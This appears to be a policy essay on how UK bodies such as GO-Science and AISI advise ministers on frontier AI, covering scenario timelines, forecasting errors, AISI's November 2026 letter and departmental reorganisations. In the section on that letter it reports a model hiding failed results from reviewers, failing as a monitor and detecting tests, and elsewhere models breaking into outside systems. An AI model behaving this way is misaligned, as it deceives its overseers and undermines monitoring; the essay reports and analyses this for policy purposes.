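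The two middle scenarios, which GO-Science describes as a continuation of current trends, also look slow. In both, AI can do tasks in software and similar fields that would take an experienced person "a month or longer". A month is about 160 working hours, which is fewer than four doublings from a horizon of 12 hours. AI would reach that level around June 2027 at METR's current pace, and around April 2028 even at the old pace.

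One objection is that a 50% success rate isn't good enough for real work, and errors in these scenarios are rare. This matters less than it seems because, according to Metavert, METR's 80% horizon is shorter than its 50% horizon by a roughly constant multiple. If the 80% horizon were a fifth as long, for example, it would reach any given length about ten months later than the 50% horizon. GO-Science gives a better answer when it says that METR's figures don't measure "broader, messier forms of cognitive work" and that it also drew on other evidence.

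GO-Science's fastest scenario, Take-Off, may also be too slow. In it, AI outperforms human experts at virtually all mental tasks from 2029. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its "AI 2027" scenario, put the chance of AI beating top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35–65%, depending on the author. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) is one group's opinion, and it sharply shortened the group's earlier forecasts, which could easily change again. But some serious forecasters think this is about as likely as not to happen in 2027 or 2028, and GO-Science has no scenario in which it does.

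Suppose officials began work on a new law in June 2026 and expected it to take 18 months. In the Take-Off scenario, the law would be in force at least a year before AI surpassed the experts. If the AI Futures Project's faster forecasts are right, the law could come too late, and testing the plan against all five scenarios would not have revealed this.

### Does it matter if scenarios are wrong?

GO-Science would say this criticism misunderstands the purpose of scenarios, which are "not predictions". A scenario that never happens can still help officials find a weak point in a plan. GO-Science also chose to describe outcomes in 2030 instead of following individual models, because details about models would soon go out of date.

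GO-Science shouldn't be faulted because Slow Burn didn't come true. But it also says its scales run from the lowest to the highest plausible outcomes for 2030, and that claim can be checked against evidence. If AI is already above the bottom of a scale in 2026, or could well pass the top speed two years early, the range is wrong and plans that pass all five tests may still fail.

Making the fast scenario too slow is a worse mistake than making the slow one a little too slow, because it leaves officials without a plan. A slow scenario that is a little too slow wastes some of their time, but its account of public opposition or a stock market fall may still be useful.

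GO-Science could fix much of this with little work. The 2026 report has a short appendix that describes only what AI can do at each of the three speeds of progress. A few people could revise those pages every three months with AISI's help and leave the longer stories alone until the next edition.

### How well have experts predicted AI?

If reports take too long, advisers could try to forecast how advanced AI will be when a minister reads them. Such forecasts have a poor record, and most of their errors are in the same direction.

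In August 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt paid professional forecasters to predict how AI would do on several tests. On MATH, a set of school competition problems, they expected the best score in June 2022 to be about 13%. Steinhardt reported in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) that it was about 50%.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran a larger study, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting competitions, and 80 experts on AI or other large risks. They made forecasts alone, discussed them in teams, then read other teams' arguments and could change their minds. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy and for persuasive explanations.

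In 2025 the institute compared the forecasts with what had happened. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to the AI progress that occurred by summer 2025.

| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
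| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters' median date for the Olympiad result was 2035 and the experts' was 2030. AI systems reached gold medal standard in July 2025.

Specialists in the field predicted AI progress better than people who were good at forecasting in general, which is some support for putting specialists close to ministers. But the specialists still greatly underestimated progress. The comparison covers only four closely related questions, so one underestimate could explain all the results, and the tournament ended just before ChatGPT came out. Across all subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both expected too much progress in some climate technologies, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology.

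A second study by the institute, also published in 2025, found a more worrying kind of mistake. It surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters on how AI might change the risk of a man-made epidemic. The median expert put the chance of one that killed over 100,000 people at 0.3% a year, but said this would rise to 1.5% if AI reached certain abilities, such as matching a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. Most of the experts thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but a model that OpenAI released in April 2025 already did so when researchers gave it the test.

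Those experts were as wrong about what models could already do as about what they would do later. Advisers can fix the first error more easily, because a tester can check what current models do before asking anyone for a forecast.

The institute now repeatedly surveys a panel of more than 300 AI experts to see how their views change. In its first results, from 2025, the average expert gave a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario by 2030, in which AI could do years of research in days or weeks. The median expert gave about a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, which include Navier–Stokes. One early success fits the earlier pattern, but it doesn't prove that 60% was a bad estimate.

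A minister should ask advisers for their best guess and for the fastest outcome they would give a one in ten chance, and should have a plan for the fast outcome. In 2022 the superforecasters gave about that chance to what then happened, though this doesn't mean the most dramatic forecast is always right.

### AISI's letter to the Prime Minister

The fastest published advice on frontier AI in the UK is a four-page letter that AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, sent to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, on Sunday 29 November 2026. The government published it the next afternoon, while Burnham was answering questions from the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs.

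| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 November | Burnham speaks to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind |
| 29 November | AISI's directors date their letter |
| 30 November | Burnham quotes the letter to MPs, the government publishes it and he announces new measures |
| 2 December | AISI publishes evidence that models are becoming harder to monitor |
| 9 December | Planned date for the National Cyber Action Plan |
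| 14–15 December | G20 meeting in Miami, before which AISI is due to publish proposed standards |

The main subject was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The directors told Burnham that AI companies were already using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence that this was speeding up development. The prospect of full self-improvement had "come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

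Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, described the evidence in the letter. Anthropic had reported that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI had valued its research agents' work in September at about twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares. Nobody outside the companies has audited either figure.

AISI had also run its own tests of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and found the model hiding failed results from reviewers. When checking transcripts for known safety violations, the model missed them in 19% of cases, and in 51% when it could also read the written reasoning. In 85% of runs, it suspected it was being tested. These results are discouraging for companies that want to use one AI to monitor another.

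The directors concluded from this that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, but prefaced the conclusion with "We believe, though remain highly uncertain". They also told Burnham that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be good enough for much more capable systems. This is a weaker claim than saying the techniques will fail, but a minister could easily confuse the two.

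"Highly uncertain" is honest, but like the International AI Safety Report's "could not rule out", it could describe very different probabilities. The American think tank IFP reached a similar position in its own review, which found good evidence of rapid progress towards automating AI research but much less understanding of how far this would speed up AI development or what risks it would bring. So the directors' uncertainty probably reflects gaps in the evidence, and more time to write probably wouldn't have reduced that uncertainty much.

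Waiting might not help either. According to Self (2026), in *Burnham*, the directors warned that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration "may only become available once it is already under way". Any delay would then also do more harm. For example, if the doubling time fell to a month and a half, the time horizon would grow about 1.6-fold during a one-month delay and about 250-fold during a twelve-month one.

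### How fast was it really?

One day passed between the date on the letter and Burnham's announcement. On METR's current trend, the time horizon grows by about 0.5% a day, so this part of the lag hardly matters.

The evidence was older. Anthropic's figure was three months old and OpenAI's was about two. A share that rose from under 1% to 26% in six months could have changed a lot in the next three, and AISI had no published way to find out. Its own tests were the most recent evidence, because OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The fastest advice in the British record therefore took between a few weeks and three months to get from evidence to decision, depending on which piece of evidence is counted.

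The speed meant that outside researchers could check some of the evidence only after Burnham had acted on the conclusion. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which came with a technical paper, appeared two days after the announcement. That short delay seems reasonable in exchange for speed.

### What did the letter cause?

On 30 November, Burnham announced a new AI Cabinet Committee, which he will chair (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He called for international agreement on four "guardrails": people keep control of AI, developers are open about risks and incidents, independent experts can check how developers manage those risks, and AI serves the public and is kept from criminals. He wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" on these guardrails during Britain's presidency in 2027. He also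 offered AISI's help to other countries and asked AI companies to be transparent.

Burnham ordered an urgent investigation into a recent cyber attack on the Department for Work and Pensions and a rapid review of every department's cyber defences. The government also promised to amend its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to commit itself to reviewing whether the new rules should cover government services.

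Sunday's letter probably put into writing what AISI had already told Burnham, rather than prompting Monday's policy by itself. The Prime Minister's Office says he had been talking to AISI "over recent days". On the Saturday, he had also telephoned Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind to ask how worried they were about the pace of progress. He then asked AISI to publish the letter, which suggests that one of its purposes was to explain his decision to everyone else.

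The attack that had forced services offline the week before is a more obvious cause of the cyber measures. Burnham told MPs there had been more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The £500 million for testing frontier AI and for cyber defence was already in the Budget. Officials are also unlikely to have designed a Cabinet committee and a plan for the G20 presidency overnight.

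The warning was also not new. AISI had published research in May on how AI systems may become harder to monitor. In July, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement saying that AI could soon accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control" it, in the text reprinted by Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Anthropic had made its own case in *When AI builds itself*. In September, Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked the AI minister whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still enough after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Her questions are in the same House of Commons letter that covered Matt Clifford's job. By the end of that month, a group of heads of state had jointly called for control of frontier AI. Brakel (2026) responded to the call in *We must pressure AI companies* for the Future of Life Institute,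 a campaigning research group.

So Burnham could have heard the main argument when he took office in July, about four months before he acted. On METR's trend, that is enough time for the time horizon to double.

The letter most likely affected the timing and strength of Burnham's public statements. He quoted its conclusion to MPs, and a warning from the government's own testers is harder to dismiss as lobbying than one from a company. It may have had more influence through the conversations that came before it. Nobody outside government can tell without knowing what AISI told him that week and which measures officials had already drafted, but a parliamentary committee could ask for both.

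### Slow decisions after fast advice

None of the measures that Burnham announced stops a company from training or releasing a model, and none gives AISI a legal right to test one. The largest, the Manchester Compact, depends on a leaders' summit in November 2027. If METR's trend holds, the time horizon will be about seven times longer by then, which would leave the Compact as far behind as a twelve-month report. The Straits Times reported that Burnham accepted the world couldn't wait that long, and AISI is due to publish its proposed standards before the Miami meeting in December 2026.

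A faster letter would not have helped with any of this, since twenty governments take months to agree even when they all have the evidence. Ministers could save more time by making some decisions in advance. For example, the new Cabinet committee could agree now on what to do if a leading company reports that AI leads more than half of its research. AISI would brief ministers within two days, and they would decide within a week whether to ask the company to delay its next release. The threshold would be partly a guess, and companies would have to report the figure honestly. But ministers could debate the threshold now, while they have time, and AISI's directors have warned that they may not have time later.

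## What happens to expertise when advisory bodies are changed

When the directors of the AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, in November 2026, they had recent test results, staff who could explain them and direct access to him. A government can take years to build that combination and lose it in one reorganisation. Burnham had abolished AISI's parent department four months earlier, but he had also moved AISI much closer to his own office, which may be one reason he acted on its advice so quickly.

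### How knowledge gets lost

The most obvious loss when an advisory body is changed is people. The Institute for Government found that 13.6% of civil servants left the service or changed department in 2021–22, the highest rate for at least a decade. At that rate, about 64 of a team of 100 testers would remain after three years. If a reorganisation doubled the rate for one of those years, about 54 would. AISI doesn't seem to publish its own turnover, which could well be higher because its staff can earn much more at AI companies.

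People who leave take knowledge that nobody wrote down. A tester might remember that a model got a low score because a tool was broken, or know which engineer at a company gives straight answers. Their replacement can read the old reports but has to make new contacts.

A replacement adviser may also need security clearance. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* reports that lengthy, restrictive checks can stop experts who haven't lived in the UK for long from contributing to classified work. AISI found that AI cyber capabilities were doubling every four months. If that rate continues, they will almost triple while someone waits six months for clearance.

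Changing an advisory body also puts its agreements with companies at risk. AISI relies on companies' promises and their trust in particular people, and a new department can take over a written agreement more easily than that trust. There is no public sign that AISI lost an agreement because of its move in July 2026. It lost access to new American models that September because of a request from the White House.

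A reorganisation can also bring in skills the old bodies lacked. GovInsider credits AISI with attracting technical experts through flexible recruitment, including "Class Approvals", which let it hire faster while keeping interviews and oversight. The government had to create a different kind of organisation because a committee that meets a few times a year could not have become a testing laboratory by adding a few members.

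### From part-time advisers to full-time testers

In 2023 the UK closed or changed most of the bodies that advised it on AI. The AI Council, set up in 2019, had members from business, universities and the public sector. The council called for a national AI strategy in its 2021 roadmap, and the government published one later that year. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government unit set up in 2018, had its own board of outside advisers.

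| Date | What the government did |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | Announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million |
| 2023 | Closed the AI Council |
| September 2023 | Ended the ethics centre's advisory board; the taskforce was by now called the Frontier AI Taskforce |
| November 2023 | Turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute |
| February 2024 | Renamed the ethics centre the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit |
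| February 2025 | Renamed the institute the AI Security Institute |
| July 2026 | Abolished the science department, moved AISI to the centre of government and created an AI Taskforce |

The institute began with a meeting in Downing Street in 2023 between Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that the pace of development was "surprising even to them". An advisory council could have passed on that warning without being able to check it.

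The government gained a lot of technical skill from these changes. The AI Security Institute's website once listed over 30 technical staff and now lists over 100, so it grew despite two changes of name. The government still took outside advice, as the taskforce had an expert board that included Yoshua Bengio.

The losses were mainly in other subjects. In 2020, the ethics centre published a large review of bias in automated decisions. When the government renamed AISI in February 2025, it said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as cyber attacks, chemical and biological weapons, and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The ethics centre's staff could still work on bias under their new name, but they no longer had a board of outsiders who could object if ministers lost interest.

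AISI's work changed less than its new name suggested. Peter Kyle, then science secretary, cited the International AI Safety Report in telling Parliament that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them (*Letter AI Security Institute*). AISI kept working on loss of control, which became the main subject of its letter to Burnham. If it had dropped that work in 2025 to concentrate on criminals and hostile states, it would have had much less to tell him.

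### The end of the science department

Burnham became Prime Minister on 20 July 2026. Patrick Vallance resigned as science minister the same day, citing personal reasons, according to Times Higher Education's *Patrick Vallance quits as science minister* (2026). Liz Kendall, the science secretary, also left the government. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, was the only one of the three to stay in post, according to Times Higher Education's *Loss of DSIT opens door to ‘fundamental policy redesign’*.

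The government divided the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) between three parts of Whitehall. Its fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, and other official pages give the new arrangement:

| Work previously in DSIT | New home |
|---|---|
| AI strategy, use of AI in the public sector, AISI | Cabinet Office, with AISI in the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet |
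| Science and innovation policy, GO-Science | Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade |
| Government Digital Service, telecoms, online safety | Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport |

The Incubator for AI, a team that builds AI tools for public services, has had three parent departments in about two years. BCS's *All change in government departments for the tech sector* describes its move from the Cabinet Office to DSIT after the 2024 election. It later joined the Government Digital Service, which has now moved to the culture department.

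Heloise Dunlop of the Institute for Government makes the best case against the break-up in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*. She argues that DSIT had just got through the disruption of being set up and could consider AI alongside other technologies and the government's digital work. Restructuring can cost hundreds of millions of pounds, including new IT, pay changes and lost productivity. She says Burnham could have given DSIT more support if he thought it was too weak.

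She also doubts that moving AI to the centre will get departments to use it, because the Government Digital Service struggled to do something similar from the Cabinet Office. This is a good argument about putting AI into public services, but it applies less to AISI, which needs the Prime Minister to listen to a test result but doesn't need every department to change how it works.

The Institute for Government itself supported part of the reorganisation. *Antonia Romeo to lead new Office for the PM and Cabinet* (Markson, 2026) reported that the institute's commission on the centre of government had recommended a similar office in 2024, and that Hannah White, the institute's chief executive, called the decision "long overdue". But Burnham could have created the office and moved AISI into it without abolishing DSIT.

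University leaders worried that research would become an "afterthought", according to Times Higher Education's *DSIT’s likely abolition criticised by university and tech leaders* (2026). Some soon changed their minds, including Adam Tickell, vice-chancellor of Birmingham, who had feared that universities would be a small part of a large business department but was enthusiastic within days. The magazine's editor thought that creating and scrapping a department in three years had wasted time, but that "what really matters is the clout and aptitude of ministers" (Times Higher Education's *Editor’s note* (2026)). That may be true of research budgets, which a strong minister can defend, but a strong minister can't replace an experienced tester.

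### Who AISI and GO-Science answer to now

AISI is part of the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, headed by Cabinet Secretary Antonia Romeo. Narayan is the minister for AI. The published announcements don't name the official AISI's directors report to from day to day, but the directors can clearly write to the Prime Minister themselves.

The new AI Taskforce is in the same office. According to the Cabinet Office, it reports to Romeo and Narayan, and its chair, Vallance, reports directly to Burnham. Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported in August that Ollie Ilott would run it as director general. Ilott was AISI's first director, so he knows what its testers can do.

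*Government Office for Science*, an official record from August 2026, confirms that GO-Science moved to the business department. Angela McLean, the GCSA, still advises the Prime Minister, and holders of her post have traditionally reported to the Cabinet Secretary. Her office is therefore in a different department from her main audience. This was also true under DSIT, but DSIT was responsible for AI and the business department mostly isn't. GO-Science isn't on the official list of public bodies under the science minister, McDonald, although this may only be because it is part of the department.

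GO-Science published its second set of AI scenarios, written with AISI and DSIT, on 15 June. Five weeks later, DSIT no longer existed, and GO-Science and AISI had different parent departments. They can still work together, but staff who used to share a department now need to arrange it between departments.

McLean may also have lost her easiest source of AI expertise, Chris Johnson, who was DSIT's chief scientific adviser. The government's fact sheet doesn't mention chief scientific advisers. If Johnson's post went to the business department, its holder would be well placed to advise on research funding but would no longer work in the department that makes AI policy. The Cabinet Office needs a scientist in an equivalent post, unless Vallance is meant to fill that gap.

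Vallance knows how to give scientific advice, having been GCSA from 2018 to 2023. But the taskforce's stated remit is to transform public services and increase growth. A chair whose success depends on getting departments to adopt AI quickly may find it awkward to tell the Prime Minister that a new model is dangerous. It helps that AISI can speak to Burnham separately, but it would help more if the government guaranteed this in writing.

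### Signs of disruption

The first few days were confused. On 24 July the new business department declined to confirm that Chris McDonald was science minister, according to Times Higher Education's *McDonald seen as likely science minister amid reshuffle confusion* (2026), though his official biography now dates his appointment to 21 July.

AISI was also slow to arrange a meeting with Parliament's Business and Trade Committee, which asked for one in July and got no confirmation for almost two months. When AISI did reply, it proposed a date when MPs would be away at party conferences. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained about this to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, on 7 September. The reorganisation may have contributed, but AISI was also investigating its own models' attacks on outside targets that summer, and replies are usually slow in August.

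On 30 November, the web page where AISI published the letter from de Zoete and Burnikell to the Prime Minister still had a footer describing AISI as part of DSIT, a department that had closed four months before.

None of this seems to have damaged AISI's main work. It found the cause of its July incident, tightened its security, was promised £120 million and tested new models that autumn. By November, Burnham was quoting its letter to MPs. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) includes a transcript in which he calls AISI "a global asset" and credits Sunak with founding it. A new Prime Minister from another party could easily have treated it as a predecessor's project.

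AISI's leadership has changed more than its work. Adam Beaumont was director in December 2025, and de Zoete had the job by September 2026. Jade Leung, the full-time chief technology officer, left that role at the end of that month. De Zoete had worked on AI before, as an adviser to Sunak when the government was setting up the institute.

A few people who move between jobs now seem to hold much of the British government's institutional memory of frontier AI. Ilott, de Zoete, Leung and Vallance have all changed posts and stayed involved. Their continued involvement has helped the government get through several reorganisations, but relying on so few people would be a serious weakness if two or three of them left together.

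### The Prime Minister's AI adviser

An adviser's job can change hands quickly. Matt Clifford became the AI Opportunities Adviser in January 2025 and left at the end of July for personal reasons, according to *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* (Markson, 2025). *PM Appoints New AI Advisor* (Greenberg) also gives his time in the post as six months. Clifford has since worked for Anthropic.

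Leung succeeded him on 15 August 2025. According to *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025), she reported to both the Prime Minister and the science secretary and split her time between Downing Street and AISI.

| Adviser | Period | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Matt Clifford | January to end of July 2025 | About 6 months |
| Vacant | 1 to 14 August 2025 | 2 weeks |
| Jade Leung | 15 August 2025 to end of September 2026 | 13½ months |
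| No successor announced | From 1 October 2026 | Just over 2 months by 5 December |

Two people have held the post in under two years, and it has been empty for more than a tenth of that time. A departmental chief scientific adviser normally serves at least three years.

The two advisers also had different expertise. Clifford was an investor, while Leung has a doctorate in AI governance and worked at OpenAI before joining the government in October 2023, according to UKTN's *Former OpenAI lead named AI advisor to Prime Minister* (2025). The government would have looked for another investor if it had valued continuity above everything else. Clifford joked that Leung was "a major upgrade on the last AI adviser", meaning himself, and for questions about dangerous models he was probably right.

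Because Leung held both jobs, the Prime Minister also had an adviser who heard about AISI's results without waiting for a formal report. She served under both Keir Starmer and Burnham, so Burnham started with an adviser who already knew the testers and the companies, though this lasted only about ten weeks.

She stepped back because of personal circumstances, giving up both her full-time jobs, and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. She kept a larger advisory role than a former adviser usually would. The Cabinet Office made her vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, so she still gives strategic advice on safety and security. These appointments are a sensible way to retain her knowledge, though she will presumably have less time to follow each new model.

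The government had not announced a successor by 5 December. In October, EconoTimes' *Burnham Seeks AI and Economic Advisers for Downing Street* (2026) relayed a Guardian report that Burnham wanted an AI adviser for his policy unit. The adviser would work on AI's effects on jobs, especially for new graduates, and advise on frontier AI and public services. It is unclear whether this is Leung's old post. If it is, the job has become broader, and the next adviser could lack the daily contact with testers that made Leung useful.

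The vacancy doesn't seem to have stopped Burnham from getting advice. He told MPs on 30 November that before speaking he had taken "considerable advice" from AISI, company leaders and others. But he had to notice for himself that these sources were saying similar things. A full-time adviser might have noticed the similarity sooner.

### Boards closed in the United States

The American government ended some advisory bodies outright. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees. One was the AI Safety and Security Board, which was less than a year old and had included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia. Another was the Cyber Safety Review Board, which was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American telephone companies.

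The AI board was mostly a way for the department to hear from company leaders, and the administration soon found other ways to talk to them. The cyber board was harder to replace because its members were still working out how the attackers got in, and a new group would have had to repeat interviews and rebuild trust with the companies.

Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, left in February 2025. The Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June, and its name changed again in 2026. It still tested Kimi K3 with AISI in July 2026, so a good deal of practical knowledge must have survived.

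The White House also went without an AI "czar" for several months after David Sacks, an investor, stepped down in spring 2026 and became an outside adviser. On 19 September, Trump promised a second czar and an "AI force", as CNBC reported in *Trump says he will appoint a new AI adviser, without providing details* (2026). Two weeks later, he put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of the force. Trump's turn from an investor to a security official resembles Britain's move from an investor to someone who worked with testers. Concern about dangerous models had grown in both countries by then.

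Expertise can take many years to rebuild after an advisory body loses its funding. In 1995 the US Congress stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment, which had produced reports on new technologies since the 1970s. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, began doing a few similar studies in 2002 but didn't create a large dedicated team until 2019.

### Australia's unfinished plan

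Australia appointed a temporary group of 12 AI experts in February 2024, mainly to advise on rules for high-risk AI. The May 2024 budget included money for a permanent advisory body to follow it. The government does not seem to have appointed anyone to that body, and in November 2025 it announced an AI Safety Institute.

An institute that can test models may well be more useful than another committee. But the temporary group finished its work in 2024, so Australia seems to have gone more than a year without a standing group of AI experts. Members who had learned how ministers use advice went back to their normal jobs. A government that plans to replace a temporary group could avoid this by keeping the group until the new body starts.

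### What happened when a US agency dismissed its experts

The clearest evidence about cutting a committee comes from air pollution regulation. The US Environmental Protection Agency sets limits on fine particles in the air, which can damage the heart and lungs. By law, a committee of seven scientists advises the agency. For each review of the limits, the committee had also relied on a panel of about 20 specialists.

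The agency disbanded the specialist panel in October 2018, in the middle of a review. The following April, the seven remaining advisers asked the agency to restore the panel or appoint a similar one, because they didn't have all the expertise they needed. The agency instead gave them a pool of consultants who answered questions in writing.

Members of the disbanded panel then met unofficially in October 2019, with help from the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group. They concluded that the annual limit of 12 micrograms per cubic metre should be lowered to between 8 and 10. Most of the official committee recommended keeping it at 12, and the agency did so in 2020. Under the next administration, a new committee thought the limit was too weak, and in 2024 the agency lowered it to 9.

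This is unusually good evidence because two groups considered much the same science at the same time, one with the specialists and one without. The comparison is imperfect because the agency had also changed who sat on the main committee, so its members might have disagreed with the specialists even after hearing them in person. People can also reasonably differ about how much protection is worth the cost.

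Former AI advisers would find it harder to do what these scientists did. Studies of air pollution are mostly public, so the panel could carry on without the government, but a dismissed AISI tester would lose access to unreleased models, AISI's private records and any secret intelligence. They could write a well-informed letter about the models they had already tested, but would soon know little more than other outsiders.

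### Should advisory bodies change as AI changes?

Leung told The Star that she worried about "the relative speed of the technology compared to the institutions" that have to respond. If the institutions are too slow, preserving them could do more harm than good. The AI Council could not have done the work of a team that can attack a simulated network. An institute that tests chatbots may need different staff when the main question is whether AI can improve itself. Long-serving experts can also become attached to old methods, as AISI did when it kept allowing internet access that had been safe with weaker models.

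Supporters of continuity can reply that advisers need to know earlier models to recognise a change. Because AISI had used the same tests for over a year, it could tell ministers that the gap between open and closed models had shrunk. A new body with new tests would have had to start the comparison again. Companies are also more likely to share sensitive information with people they expect to keep dealing with.

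After examining AI safety, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee said in *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026) that the UK must "retain, resource and constantly refresh" its expertise at the frontier. They warned that AISI's work depends on voluntary cooperation and access to talent, and said the government must protect both.

Governments seem to benefit most from keeping staff, test records, clearances and company agreements, which are slow to rebuild. Remits, committee members and the subjects of tests should change more often. A government can hire experts on self-improving AI without moving the whole institute to a new parent department. When it needs a new body, it can run the old one alongside it for a few months, keep the test data in a form the new staff can use and ask departing experts to stay on part-time, as Leung did.

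This view rests on a few cases, and it is hard to separate the effects of a reorganisation from those of other events in 2026. Burnham listened to AISI in November after it moved closer to him, but he had also just seen a serious cyber attack and heard warnings from AI companies. He might have listened just as closely if AISI had stayed in DSIT, and there is no comparison case to test this.

The National Cyber Security Centre could serve as a partial comparison, because it competes for some of the same technical staff and stayed in GCHQ. Suppose 15% of AISI's testers left in the year before the move and 25% in the year after, while the centre's rate rose from 10% to 15%. Five of the ten percentage points in AISI's increase might then reflect better offers from industry. The other five or so would be left for the reorganisation and anything else that affected only AISI. The government could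 make the same comparison for the time it takes to fill a vacancy. AISI has only about 100 testers, so one team leaving together for a start-up could produce a difference that size. The government would therefore need several years of figures and some interviews with people who left.
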